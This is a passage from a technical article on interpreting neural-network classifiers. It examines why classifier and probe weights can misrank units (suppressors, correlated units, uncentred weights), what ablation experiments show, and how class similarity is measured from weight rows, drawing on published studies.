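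They also acknowledge that real suppressors probably have some relation to the class. If a unit carries a faint class signal but mostly cancels noise, its correct importance is unclear.

### Beyond linear classifiers

A class's logit is a linear function of the units in its weight table, however complicated the network that produces them, so the ordinary pattern calculation applies to the table. Explaining the same logit in terms of pixels is harder because a pixel's effect changes from image to image.

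*PatternNet*, an earlier extension, estimates a pattern for each unit and passes these back through the network. According to Gjølbye and colleagues, it has shown weaknesses on non-linear tests with suppressors. Their own method, PatternLocal, has three steps:

1. Fit a linear model that approximates the network around one input, for instance with LIME.
2. Give each training example a weight according to how close it is to that input.
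3. Use the weighted examples to calculate the covariance of each feature with the linear model's output, and divide it by the output's variance plus a small penalty.

One illustration uses three inputs, x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, where the class depends on whether s1 and s2 have the same sign. The best classifier computes (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3), which equals s1 × s2. Around any given data point, the weight on x3 is proportional to s1 − s2, so it is usually nonzero and changes from one data point to the next, although x3 contains only noise. In a simulation with 2,500 examples, LIME and two similar methods gave x3 substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

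The result depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Gjølbye and colleagues' calculation for x3 uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very small round neighbourhood, the inputs would vary about equally in every direction, so the correlations that reveal the noise would nearly disappear. The pattern would then be almost proportional to the weights again.

Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on images with simple shapes hidden in noise, using networks that were right more than 90% of the time. It clearly beat the other explanation methods on the non-linear tasks. But it was no better than simple edge detectors, which don't use the network, when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was correlated. They tuned each method's settings on validation images for which the correct answer was known, which would be impossible for most real networks. PatternLocal also needs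 training examples similar to the input, with objects in roughly the same position, as in medical scans.

### How correlated units share weight

Large weights can also mislead when both units carry the signal. If two units each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the output, because the units nearly always have similar values. The table compares three choices of weights. The second column gives the standard deviation of the change in output relative to the first choice, whose output has a standard deviation of about 1.

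| Weights | Typical change in output | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (0.995, 0.995) |
| (1, 0) | 0.07 | (1, 0.99) |
| (1.5, −0.5) | 0.14 | (1.005, 0.985) |

The second unit's weight ranges from 0.5 to −0.5, although its relationship to the output barely changes. A small difference in the training data or the penalty can move a classifier from one row to another. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of 0.99 makes the uncertainty of each weight about seven times as large as it would be without it. The activation pattern is much more stable because its values for both units include the signal they share.

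Sharing weight also affects how the units in a large group rank. If a squared penalty spreads a total weight of 1.5 over ten nearly identical units, each gets about 0.15. A single unit with a weight of 0.5 will rank above all ten, even if the group matters more to the class. Under an absolute penalty, which of the ten keeps its weight may depend on chance.

*Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (Arps, Samih and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of how much rankings can change. The researchers trained probes to predict, from a language network's activations at each word, whether the word begins, continues or ends a phrase, or is a phrase by itself. They trained probes on ordinary English sentences and on two altered versions, in which they replaced a third or two thirds of the words with others that fit the same grammatical position. For example, "Pierre Vinken, 61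 years old" became "Pierre Berry, 5,400 years old".

They ranked the units with Linguistic Correlation Analysis and measured how many of the top units two rankings had in common:

| Top share of units | Original and one third replaced | Original and two thirds replaced | One third and two thirds replaced | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.2% | 16.2% | 15.2% | 1% |
| 5% | 19.8% | 16.6% | 21.2% | 5% |
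| 10% | 25.4% | 20.7% | 26.6% | 10% |
| 20% | 35.7% | 29.6% | 34.4% | 20% |
| 50% | 59.1% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 50% |

The top 1% is about 100 units, and any two rankings share only 15 to 21 of them. This is still far more than chance, so the very top of the list is not arbitrary. Further down, the agreement is much closer to chance, and for the top half it is only slightly better than chance.

Arps and colleagues suggest that the probe relies more on grammar and less on meaning when the sentences are nonsense, and so uses different units. If so, the two altered versions should agree with each other clearly better than either does with the original. They agree only slightly better for the top 10%, and for the top 1% they agree less with each other than either does with the original.

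Correlated units could explain much of the difference. The probes did about equally well with the top-ranked units, the bottom-ranked units or a random selection, and 20–30% of the units were enough to match the accuracy of all of them. Many different sets of units can therefore predict the class about equally well. The penalties may also have set many weights to zero or nearly zero, which would make the ranking of those units largely arbitrary.

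Training the probe twice on the same sentences would show how much the rankings vary between runs. Arps and colleagues did something similar for a related task, reconstructing a sentence's full grammatical tree. The trees from two runs agreed with a score of 96.3 out of 100, which shows that the predictions are stable, but the weights could still differ. Retraining on random subsets of the data would also show how often each unit stays near the top of the ranking.

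### Distinctive features and typical ones

Even without suppressors or duplicates, weights favour features that distinguish a class over those that are typical of it. Suppose one unit responds to a bird's head and another to its tail. Both carry the same signal, with a variance of 1, but the noise variance is 0.1 in the head unit and 1 in the tail unit. The best linear classifier gives the head unit ten times the weight of the tail unit, because the tail unit's weight reflects how useful it is once the classifier has the head unit. The activation pattern measures how much each unit changes when a bird is present, so it gives them equal values.

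Chen and Sun (2023), in *Extracting Class Activation Maps from Non-Discriminative Features as well*, studied how this affects heatmaps of objects. A class activation map multiplies a class's weights by the unpooled channel activations at each position in an image to show where the evidence for the class is. These maps often highlight the head of a sheep and miss its legs. In a photograph of a bus, the map for "bus" can miss areas that the weights for "car" or "train" highlight, because those areas do not help tell the classes apart.

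Their alternative makes the final map without the weights. For each class, they group the activations from many image positions into clusters, which may correspond to parts such as heads, legs and bodies. They keep the clusters that the classifier confidently assigns to the class, then highlight the positions in a new image that resemble those clusters. They also subtract positions that resemble typical backgrounds.

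On a standard set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, the ordinary maps covered 65.2% of the objects' pixels and the new ones covered 77.2%. In both cases, about 65% of the highlighted pixels belonged to the object. The network's activations therefore contained information about parts of the objects that the class weights had largely left out of the ordinary maps. The new maps also rescale the activations at each position, so the weights may not account for the entire difference.

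A weakness specific to clusters is that they can include things that are typical of a class's photographs but not part of the object. In one of Chen and Sun's examples, the new map covers more of a train but also more of the railway track.

Whether a feature is distinctive depends on the other classes. If a classifier separates dogs from trucks, a unit that responds to fur is very useful. If all the classes are breeds of dog with similar fur, the same unit may have a centred weight of zero for every breed, although it is active in every picture. Its activation pattern would also be close to zero, because its activity doesn't vary with the breed.

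## Does removing the top-ranked units change the decision?

Removing the top-ranked units often changes the decision, but the size or even the direction of the change can differ from what you would expect from their weights. In a classifier that takes input from all layers, removing an early unit also changes the later units that depend on it, and the classifier weights those units too.

### Direct and total effects

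Suppose that raising u2 by 1 in the toy network raises the layer 2 unit u3 by 0.8 and leaves u4 alone. Dog's weights are −0.5 on u2 and 1.5 on u3. The direct effect of u2 on dog's logit is the change when u3 stays fixed, which is −0.5. The total effect also includes the change in u3:

total effect = −0.5 + 0.8 × 1.5 = +0.7

In the weight table, u2 counts against dog, but making it more active raises dog's logit. The signs reverse for the other classes too:

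| | Direct effect of u2 | Effect through u3 | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | −0.5 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| cat | −0.4 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| truck | 0.9 | −2.16 | −1.26 |

The reversal occurs in every equivalent version of the weight table. In each one, u2's direct effect on dog's logit relative to truck's is −1.4, and its total effect is +1.96.

With more layers, the general formula is

total effect of unit j on logit k = w(k, j) + sum over later units m of (change in m per unit change in j) × w(k, m)

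where the change in m includes whatever reaches it through the units in between.

These changes vary from image to image because the units are nonlinear. On the example image, u2 is 0.2 and u3 is 0.1. Setting u2 to zero lowers u3's weighted sum by 0.16, to −0.06, which the ReLU turns into zero. Dog's logit gains 0.10 because u2's negative contribution disappears, but loses the 0.15 that u3 was adding, so it falls from 1.05 to 1.00. From u2's weight alone, we would expect it to rise to 1.15. The logit would rise on an image where u3 is off with or without u2, so the same unit, with the same weight, can favour dog on one image and count against it on another.

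### Is a NeuroView weight a causal link?

Barberan and colleagues are right that NeuroView gives each unit a "direct, causal link" to the decision, if this means the direct effect, because the network multiplies each unit's code by its weight. But each layer also feeds the next, so the weight equals the total effect only for units in the last layer. In the VGG11 version, the weights of 2,240 of the 2,752 channels may therefore omit part of those channels' effect.

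Barberan and colleagues take the negative weights on early-layer units in the AlexNet trained on stylised images to mean that these units contribute negatively. But the later layers are computed from the early ones, so an early unit with a negative weight could still raise the class's logit overall, as u2 does for dog. Their experiments never remove a unit, so they don't measure whether these units raise or lower the logit.

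NeuroView's design would make the measurement fairly easy. Researchers could cut a channel's path to the classifier to measure the direct effect, its path to the next layer to measure the indirect effect, or both to measure the total. The logit changes from cutting each path separately would add up exactly to the change from cutting both.

### What about a probe's weights?

A probe is not part of the network, so its weights don't show whether the network uses a unit. Two networks could be identical except for their last layers, with the first computing its dog score from u3 and the second from u4. Their units would have the same activations on every image, so a probe trained on the same labels would have the same weights for both. But setting u3 to zero would change only the first network's dog score. To find out whether a network uses a unit, someone has to change the unit inside the network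 and look at the network's output.

### Removing time steps from NeuroView-RNN

*NeuroView-RNN* tests removal by averaging a class's weights at each time step and setting the steps with the highest averages to zero. The main test uses a GRU on Chinatown, a dataset with two classes and 24 time steps.

| Time steps set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96.4% |
| 1 | 72.7% |
| 5 | 43.87% |
| 10 | 89.5% |

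The paper attributes the recovery to the signs of the weights. Each class has about five time steps with high positive weights, so removing ten also removes steps with negative weights.

This explanation is plausible, but it makes the fall in accuracy weaker evidence that the top steps are informative. The ten steps include the first five, so the network has less information with ten removed than with five, yet its accuracy is twice as high. The fall to 43.87% therefore can't be explained by lost information, though it can be explained by a shift in the balance between the classes. Suppose that on a typical series the positive steps add 5 to class 0's lead, the negative steps subtract 5, and the actual class moves the lead up or down by 1. Without the positive steps, the lead is always around −5 and the network always predicts class 1. Removing the negative steps as well brings the lead back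 to around zero, where any remaining information about the class can determine the prediction.

It is also unclear whether the Chinatown test zeroed the inputs or the classifier's weights. The main text describes setting time steps to zero to omit information from the series, which suggests the inputs, but the table's caption describes removing the top weights. If the input at step 5 is zero, the GRU's state at that step still carries information from steps 1 to 4, and the classifier still applies its step 5 weights to that state. Zeroing the input also changes the later states. Zeroing the state only where it enters the classifier would instead measure the state's direct effect on the output.

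In the appendix, the paper says explicitly that it set the input data to zero. These tests use an LSTM on the insect wingbeat recordings and give the accuracy for class 0 alone:

| Time steps set to zero | Steps with the most positive weights | Steps with negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| 5 | 77.2% | 81.1% |
| 10 | 70.0% | 82.2% |
| 20 | 68.3% | not tested |
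| 30 | 61.1% | not tested |

The results go in the direction the weights predict, and the decline is much steadier than on Chinatown. But the improvement from removing negative steps is tiny. It amounts to two series if the class has 180 test series, a size that fits all the percentages. The decline could also mean only that the network predicts "class 0" less often for every series, which would improve its accuracy on other classes. Measuring accuracy on all classes and comparing these results with the removal of randomly chosen steps would help settle this.

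### Ablation in the probe and in the network

Dalvi and colleagues removed units in two places, and the results answer different questions. In the probe, they kept the top or bottom 10% of units and set the other inputs to zero. They also trained new probes on the same subsets. Here are some of the results:

| Network and task | All units | Top 10%, others zeroed | Bottom 10%, others zeroed | Top 10%, retrained | Bottom 10%, retrained |
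|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English part of speech | 93.5% | 69.8% | 15.8% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| Translation, English semantic tags | 90.1% | 51.5% | 16.3% | 85.6% | 73.4% |
| Translation, French morphology | 88.0% | 25.2% | 17.3% | 73.5% | 65.8% |
| Next-word, English part of speech | 92.9% | 54.2% | 18.4% | 85.8% | 62.4% |
| Next-word, German part of speech | 92.3% | 39.7% | 16.7% | 87.2% | 41.7% |

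The results without retraining mostly confirm that the probe relies on the units to which it gave large weights, but they are weak evidence of where the information is. For English parts of speech, the original probe gets only 15.8% from the bottom units, while a new probe gets 80.6% from them.

None of this changes the translation network, so Dalvi and colleagues also set units to zero in that network and measured translation quality with BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. They compared the probe's rankings with a ranking that uses no linguistic labels. For this second ranking, they trained several networks on the same task and scored each unit by its highest correlation with any unit in another network. The idea is that the units most important to the task will appear in all the separately trained networks.

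Removing the top 50 units in this cross-network ranking, or 2.5% of the total, reduced BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 reduced it by only 0.5. The next-word network showed the same pattern in its predictions.

Removing units in the order of the probe's rankings for parts of speech or semantic tags did less damage than starting from the top of the cross-network ranking, but more than starting from the bottom. The translation network therefore uses some of the units that the probe ranks highly. But the units at the bottom of the cross-network ranking are the ones expected to matter least, so removing random units would be a stricter comparison.

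BLEU is also too broad to show that a unit for verbs affects verbs in particular. Dalvi and colleagues mention more specific evidence from preliminary experiments, in which changing units for verb tense switched the translation between present and past.

### Information that a model encodes and information it uses

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested both whether the top units are informative and whether the model uses them. They compared three rankings:

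- The linear ranking sorts units by their average absolute weight over all the labels in a probe with an elastic-net penalty.
- The Gaussian ranking comes from a probe that assumes bell-shaped activations. It adds whichever unit most improves the probe's performance, one at a time.
- Probeless, the ranking by differences in mean activation, is Antverg and Belinkov's own.

The labels were grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender. The main experiments used three layers of M-BERT, a multilingual version of BERT, with nine languages. This gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

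Researchers usually test a ranking with the probe that produced it, which makes it hard to tell whether a good result comes from the ranking or the probe. Antverg and Belinkov therefore tested both the linear and the Gaussian probe with all three rankings, the same rankings in reverse, and a random order.

In almost half the combinations, every ranking beat the random order, which beat every reversed ranking. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of units. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or reversed units than the linear probe did with its own best units. In other cases, the linear probe did better with random or reversed units because the Gaussian probe failed to model the activations.

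A control task with random labels showed that the Gaussian probe succeeded partly by memorising words. Its ranking was still good for small sets of units. Even the linear probe did better with the Gaussian probe's top few units than with its own, though its own ranking was better for larger sets.

Antverg and Belinkov then tested which units M-BERT uses by changing the top units of each ranking inside the model and looking at the words it produced. They did this in English, Spanish and French.

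The first method was to set the units to zero. Zeroing about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, did not affect the output, whichever ranking was used. The errors that did appear were mostly common words or meaningless punctuation, and reversed rankings sometimes did better than the originals. One possible reason is that the words were visible to the model, so it only had to reproduce them, which may not take many units.

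The second method moves a word's activations towards those of another label:

new activation = old activation + α × (mean for the new label − mean for the old label)

The multiplier α falls from 8 for the highest-ranked unit to 0 for the lowest. If the change works as intended, "makes" becomes "made", which changes the grammar but keeps the verb. "Prepared" would count as a failure because it is a different verb.

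For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving the top 50 Probeless units changed the gender but kept the word in 37% of predictions, and made 49% of all predictions wrong in some way. Setting the same units to zero produced no such changes and made only 1% of predictions wrong. Someone who had only zeroed the units might have concluded that M-BERT doesn't use them.

The table gives some results for layer 2. Each percentage is the share of predictions that had changed as intended when moving more units stopped helping. The number after it is how many units had been moved by that point.

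| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39%, 60 units | 26%, 150 units | 38%, 30 units |
| Spanish number | 28%, 110 units | 19%, 100 units | 35%, 60 units |
| Spanish gender | 29%, 50 units | 25%, 80 units | 37%, 50 units |
| French tense | 10%, 110 units | 1%, 90 units | 13%, 70 units |
| English number | 4%, 70 units | 2%, 60 units | 6%, 90 units |

The Gaussian ranking, which was best at finding a few informative units, is the worst here. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but isn't the same. With this method, reversed rankings had no effect on the output, so the order of the units matters.

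They also conclude that Probeless is best at finding units the model uses, but the test favours Probeless. Probeless ranks units by the difference between label means, and the intervention moves each unit in proportion to that difference. The top Probeless units therefore tend to move furthest, which could produce more changes even if the model relied equally on other units. Moving every unit by the same number of standard deviations would be a fairer comparison. Probeless also caused more errors of other kinds, and in XLM-R, another multilingual model, the linear ranking did about as well.

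The second method's success fits the earlier distinction between weights and activation patterns. Differences between label means follow the activation patterns, so the intervention changes the units roughly as a real change of tense or gender would. But a multiplier of 8 goes far beyond the usual difference and may push the activations outside the model's normal range.

### Overall accuracy and single classes

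In image networks, a long-running disagreement concerns whether units that respond mainly to one class are important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured this with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (mean on the unit's top class − mean on other classes) / (sum of the two means)

A unit with a mean activation of 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Like Probeless, the index uses class means and no classifier weights.

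Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and measured the network's overall loss. On handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it had a rank correlation of only 0.095, where 1 would mean identical orders. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues suggested that selective units might be harmful, and that studying them might be a misleading way to understand a network.

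*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the test but looked at each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responds to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in the class it affected most, though selectivity still didn't predict the drop in overall accuracy.

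Zhou and colleagues say the two sets of results are compatible, and this is clearly right for networks with many classes. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by 0.06 points. Averaging is a weaker explanation for digits and CIFAR-10, where the same loss in one of ten classes would lower the average by 2.3 points. The networks may also have differed. The convolutional networks of Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. In their experiments, batch normalisation made units less selective and networks more robust to losing units.

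The largest drop in any class may also be due to chance, since there are 365 classes. The waterfall result is more convincing because the other damaged classes were fountains and hot springs. Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random units made almost no difference.

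*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) gives the clearest example. It measures how well a network distinguishes one scene from all others, with guessing at 50%, so answering "ski resort" more often doesn't by itself improve the score. These are the results for ski resorts after removing units from a layer of 512:

| Units removed | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all classes |
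|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty units are nearly enough for the network to recognise a ski resort, and it can barely do so without them. Other classes showed a similar pattern. On average, removing the top 20 units for a class reduced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%.

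These experiments show that a class can depend on a small group of units, but they find the group by removing units and measuring the damage. Ranking units by weight may select a different group. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017), in *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, compared the two approaches for shrinking AlexNet. When they removed half the filters in a layer, accuracy was 16% to 25% higher if they chose the filters by measured damage rather than by average outgoing weight.

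Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of the absolute values of a unit's incoming weights helped predict the damage from removing it, both overall and for single classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that incoming weights indicate a unit's importance. But incoming weights determine what activates a unit, while a class's row contains the units' outgoing weights, so these results don't validate ranking units by that row.

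Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units, since it only tests a network that already has them. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) trained networks with a penalty that discourages selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results showed that networks don't need to learn selective units and sometimes do worse with them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity matters for learning in the first epochs (passes through the training data). A trained network may therefore depend on its bed unit even if a network trained differently could recognise bedrooms without one.

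### Zeros, averages and spare copies

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the unit's activation. In the toy example, u4 is always close to 2.0. Setting it to zero on the example image changes the logits from (1.05, 0.84, −1.89) to (0.25, −0.16, −0.09) and raises truck's probability from 2.8% to 30%. Replacing it with its average of 2.0 changes nothing. u4 is therefore very important by the first test but unimportant by the second. Both results are correct, because the classifier's output depends on u4 being near 2.0, but u4's small variations carry almost no information about the class.

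When Morcos and colleagues removed many units from networks trained on CIFAR-10, replacing the units with their averages did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. This is probably because a ReLU unit that responds to something rare is usually at zero, so it seldom takes its average value. Setting many units to their averages makes them all slightly active at once.

Damage from an ablation doesn't prove that the unit carries information about the class, either, since removing a suppressor also does damage.

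Redundancy causes the opposite error. If two units carry the same signal and either is enough for the right answer, removing only one has no effect, so both look unimportant. Removing both shows that the network depends on the signal. Abbasi-Asl and Yu removed 102 of the 256 filters in AlexNet's second layer, and accuracy fell only from 57% to 54%. Their procedure tended to keep at least one filter from each group that responds to similar patterns, so most of the removed filters may have been doing useful work that the remaining ones could take over.

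The same problem affects the units that researchers now select with probes in large language models. Most of the H-Neurons in Gemma 3 4B, for example, have duplicates, so setting one to zero might leave the model's answers unchanged even if the model relies on the information that unit encodes. A fair test would remove each unit together with its duplicates and compare the effect with that of removing random groups of the same size, because removing more units does more damage whatever they encode.

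## Do similar classes have similar weights?

In the last layers of image networks, similar classes tend to have similar weights, although "similar" often means that the classes look alike or appear in the same surroundings. Nobody seems to have checked whether this holds for classifiers that take input from every layer. Barberan and colleagues expect it to hold for NeuroView, but their claim could mean several things, and they don't measure the similarity of any two classes.

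### The same histogram, the same layers or the same units

By "weight distributions", Barberan and colleagues could mean the histogram of a class's weights (how many are large or small, positive or negative), its layer profile, or the pattern of weights over particular units. In this invented classifier, the three don't go together:

| | u1 (layer 1) | u2 (layer 1) | u3 (layer 2) | u4 (layer 2) |
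|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

A and B have the same histogram, since each row consists of a 1, a 2 and two zeros. They also have the same layer profile, with a total weight of 1 in layer 1 and 2 in layer 2. But they use none of the same units. A and C have the same layer profile and use the same units, but any change in the units' activations that raises A's logit lowers C's.

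A histogram of a class's weights can't show which units the class uses, because shuffling the weights among the units would ruin the classifier but leave the histogram unchanged. *An interpretation of the final fully connected layer* (Siddhartha, 2022) proposes that each class's last-layer weights follow an asymmetric Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that fall off at different rates on the two sides. It tests this by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of a class's positive weights, apparently in order of size. In two ResNets and a vision transformer, the lines matched a large part of the weights for tricycles, websites and whiptail lizards. These classes have almost nothing in common, so the shared shape is not a sign of similarity. The test is also loose, because the positive half of a bell curve would look nearly straight over much of its range too.

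Barberan and colleagues plotted the weights by layer for two classes from a NeuroView AlexNet trained on UrbanSound8k, recordings of ten kinds of city sound. Both classes had most of their large positive weights in the last two convolutional layers. Class 4 also had negative weights in the first layer, while class 8 had hardly any in the first three. Barberan and colleagues conclude that different mechanisms are at work, but they don't say which sounds these are or how alike they are. Drilling and jackhammers, both in the dataset, would have been an obvious pair to compare.

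Much of a layer profile may come from the network rather than the class. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two 12-layer networks of the same size, both fine-tuned on ImageNet. One had been pretrained on labelled images and the other by filling in hidden parts of images. Their most important units were spread over the layers in almost opposite ways. Two unrelated classes in one network could therefore have more similar layer profiles than the same class in two networks.

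### Measuring how far two classes share units

The usual measure is the cosine:

cosine of rows v and w = (sum of v × w over all units) / (length of v × length of w)

The length of a row is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The cosine is 1 if one row is a positive multiple of the other and −1 if it is a negative multiple. It is 0 if the positive and negative products cancel out or if, as with A and B, no unit has a nonzero weight in both rows.

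Rank correlation uses only the order of the weights, so a few very large ones can't dominate it. Top-k overlap counts how many of the k highest-ranked units two classes have in common. Both require a decision about signs, and for the toy classifier this decision reverses the answer:

| Measure | dog and cat | dog and truck |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.96 | −0.99 |
| Rank correlation of the weights | 1 | −1 |
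| Rank correlation of the absolute weights | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Shared units among the top two by weight | 2 | 0 |
| Shared units among the top one by absolute weight | 1 | 1 |

Dog is more similar to truck than to cat when we compare absolute weights. Dog and truck both rely on unit u3, but it counts for one class and against the other. This should be common, because a unit that separates two classes well will often have large weights with opposite signs for them. Anyone who claims that similar classes rely on the same units therefore needs to say whether the sign matters.

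Overlap should also be compared with chance. Two lists of 20 units drawn at random from the 2,752 in the VGG11 version of NeuroView would share 0.15 units on average, so an overlap of even three units would be far above chance.

Another weakness of the cosine is that it depends on the scale of the units, as a ranking by absolute weight does, unless we first multiply each weight by its unit's standard deviation. For example, making u3's weights ten times smaller and its activations ten times larger would lower the cosine between the dog and cat weights from 0.96 to 0.81.

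The cosine also misses similarity that comes from duplicate units. If, in the invented classifier, u2 is nearly a copy of u1 and u4 is nearly a copy of u3, then A and B have almost the same logit on every image, although their cosine is 0. Subtracting each image's average logit and then correlating the two classes' logits over many images would reveal the similarity. But that correlation measures whether two classes respond to the same signal, whether or not the signal comes from the same units.

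### Why the weights must be centred

Because softmax ignores anything added equally to every class, a cosine computed from raw weights can take very different values for the same classifier. Here are the cosines for three versions of the toy table that make identical predictions:

| Version | dog and cat | dog and truck | cat and truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| 3 added to every weight | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
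| Column medians subtracted | −0.48 | −0.81 | −0.13 |

Adding 3 to every weight gives all the rows a large common part, so even dog and truck look alike. Subtracting the medians makes dog and cat look opposed. Centring, which subtracts the average row from every row, recovers the original weights from each version and restores the cosine of −0.99.

Adding 3 to every weight also changes the layer profiles. Layer 1's share of truck's absolute weight rises from 20% in the original table to 74%.

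The distance between two rows is safer because it is the same in every version. It is 0.52 for dog and cat, and 4.62 for dog and truck. But distance also depends on the lengths of the rows, so a class with large weights will seem far from every other class.

The blog post *Quantifying class relationships by training DNN classifiers* compares the last-layer rows of ResNet-50 after subtracting each row's average over the units. This is the wrong average to subtract because, although it removes a constant added to every weight in the table, it doesn't remove a constant added to one column. If we add 3 to the u1 column alone, which also changes no prediction, the dog–truck cosine after this correction is 0.38.

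The problem also affects class hierarchies built from weights. *NBDT* (2020), a method for turning a network's last layer into a decision tree, divides each row by its length and then repeatedly joins the most similar classes or groups of classes. *HCL-FF* (2026) builds its hierarchy the same way, and neither method centres the weights. This procedure would join cat with truck before either joined dog in the version of the toy table with the medians subtracted.

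### The average cosine is fixed in advance

Centring also determines what the average cosine must be. Suppose that C centred rows all have length 1. They add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too. Multiplying out that square gives C terms for the rows with themselves, each equal to 1, and C(C − 1) terms for pairs of different rows, each equal to a cosine:

0 = C + C(C − 1) × (average cosine)

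average cosine = −1/(C − 1)

For the four classes A to D, two of the six pairs have a cosine of −1 and the others have a cosine of 0, so the average is −1/3, as predicted. The toy classes average −0.34 rather than −0.5 because truck's row is longer than the others. When rows differ in length, the formula still holds for the average dot product of two rows divided by the average squared length.

| Number of classes | 2 | 3 | 10 | 18 | 100 | 1,000 |
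|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | −1 | −0.5 | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.001 |

A cosine of 0 is therefore well above average among three classes but ordinary among a thousand. Among two, it is impossible.

With two classes, softmax training pushes the two rows of weights toward mirror images of each other, whatever the classes are. The training factors for the two rows always sum to zero, so each step moves the rows by equal and opposite amounts. Any departure from an exact mirror image comes from their random starting values. This explains a result in *NeuroView-RNN* for Chinatown, the dataset with 24 time steps, where the positive weights of one class are the negative weights of the other. *NeuroView-RNN* attributes the result to the aim of two-class classification, which it describes as making the weights differ, but two nearly identical classes would also have mirrored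 weights.

The paper also describes steps 4 to 7 as most important for class 0 and steps 0 to 3 as most important for class 1. In a mirrored table, a step with a large positive weight for one class has an equally large negative weight for the other, so both classes depend on all eight steps.

### One similar pair among 18 fungi

*NeuroView-RNN* measures class similarity on Fungi, a dataset with 18 classes and 201 time steps, using the cosine between the classes' weights for the GRU. Class 5 is close to class 16 and far from class 9. In plots of the weights, class 5 also looks similar to class 16 and different from class 9.

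This shows only that the cosine agrees with the plots, which display the same weights. Every class would have a nearest and a farthest neighbour even if the weights were random. To support the claim that similar classes have similar weights, the paper would need independent evidence that classes 5 and 16 are similar. The classes are species of fungi, so a biological family tree could have provided that evidence.

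The network's mistakes would have been little help here, because with an accuracy of 98.92% it probably misclassified just two of 186 test series. The paper remarks that if the network mistook class 5 for class 9, the weights would explain the mistake. It seems more natural to expect the network to mistake class 5 for class 16.

### Last-layer weights and the meanings of words

The evidence is better for ordinary last layers. *Quantifying class relationships by training DNN classifiers* lists the ImageNet classes whose rows are most similar to the Dungeness crab's. Other crabs come first, then seafood, then food in general. This is one example judged by eye. The order suggests that some of the photographs show crabs on plates.

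Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, used WordNet as an outside standard. WordNet is a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. Golden retrievers are at level 18, below "retriever", "dog", "mammal" and so on, up to "entity" at level 1. For eight networks trained on the 100 classes of Mini-ImageNet, they took these steps:

1. Compute the cosine between every two rows of the last layer.
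2. Link the classes in a tree that keeps the strongest similarities.
3. For each link, find the most specific WordNet category that contains both classes, and note its level.
4. Average the levels over all links.

The averages were between 7.1 and 7.6. Trees built from WordNet's similarity measures scored about 8.5, roughly the best possible score. A dog and a garbage truck share no category deeper than level 4, so random links would presumably score much lower than 7, but the study gives no figure for them. The score also depends on how finely WordNet divides a subject. Two breeds of dog can share a category at level 14 or deeper, while the whole path to "coral reef" has only eight levels, so linking dogs correctly raises a network's score more than linking landforms correctly.

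Two classes can have similar weights because they look alike or appear together, even if they are far apart in WordNet, which groups words by meaning. In one network, the row for coral reefs was close to the rows for the rock beauty, a fish that lives on them, and for boletes, mushrooms that grow in clumps and look rather like coral. In another network, robins and stages had similar weights, perhaps because the instruments on a stage resemble branches.

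Two networks had no classifier for these classes, so Filus and colleagues compared their activations, aggregated by class, instead of weights. The scores were 7.68 and 7.82, higher than those of all eight classifiers with the same kind of tree. The comparison is loose because the networks also differed in their training. Still, it fits the idea that weights tend to reflect what distinguishes a class more than what is typical of it.

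### How the similarity develops during training

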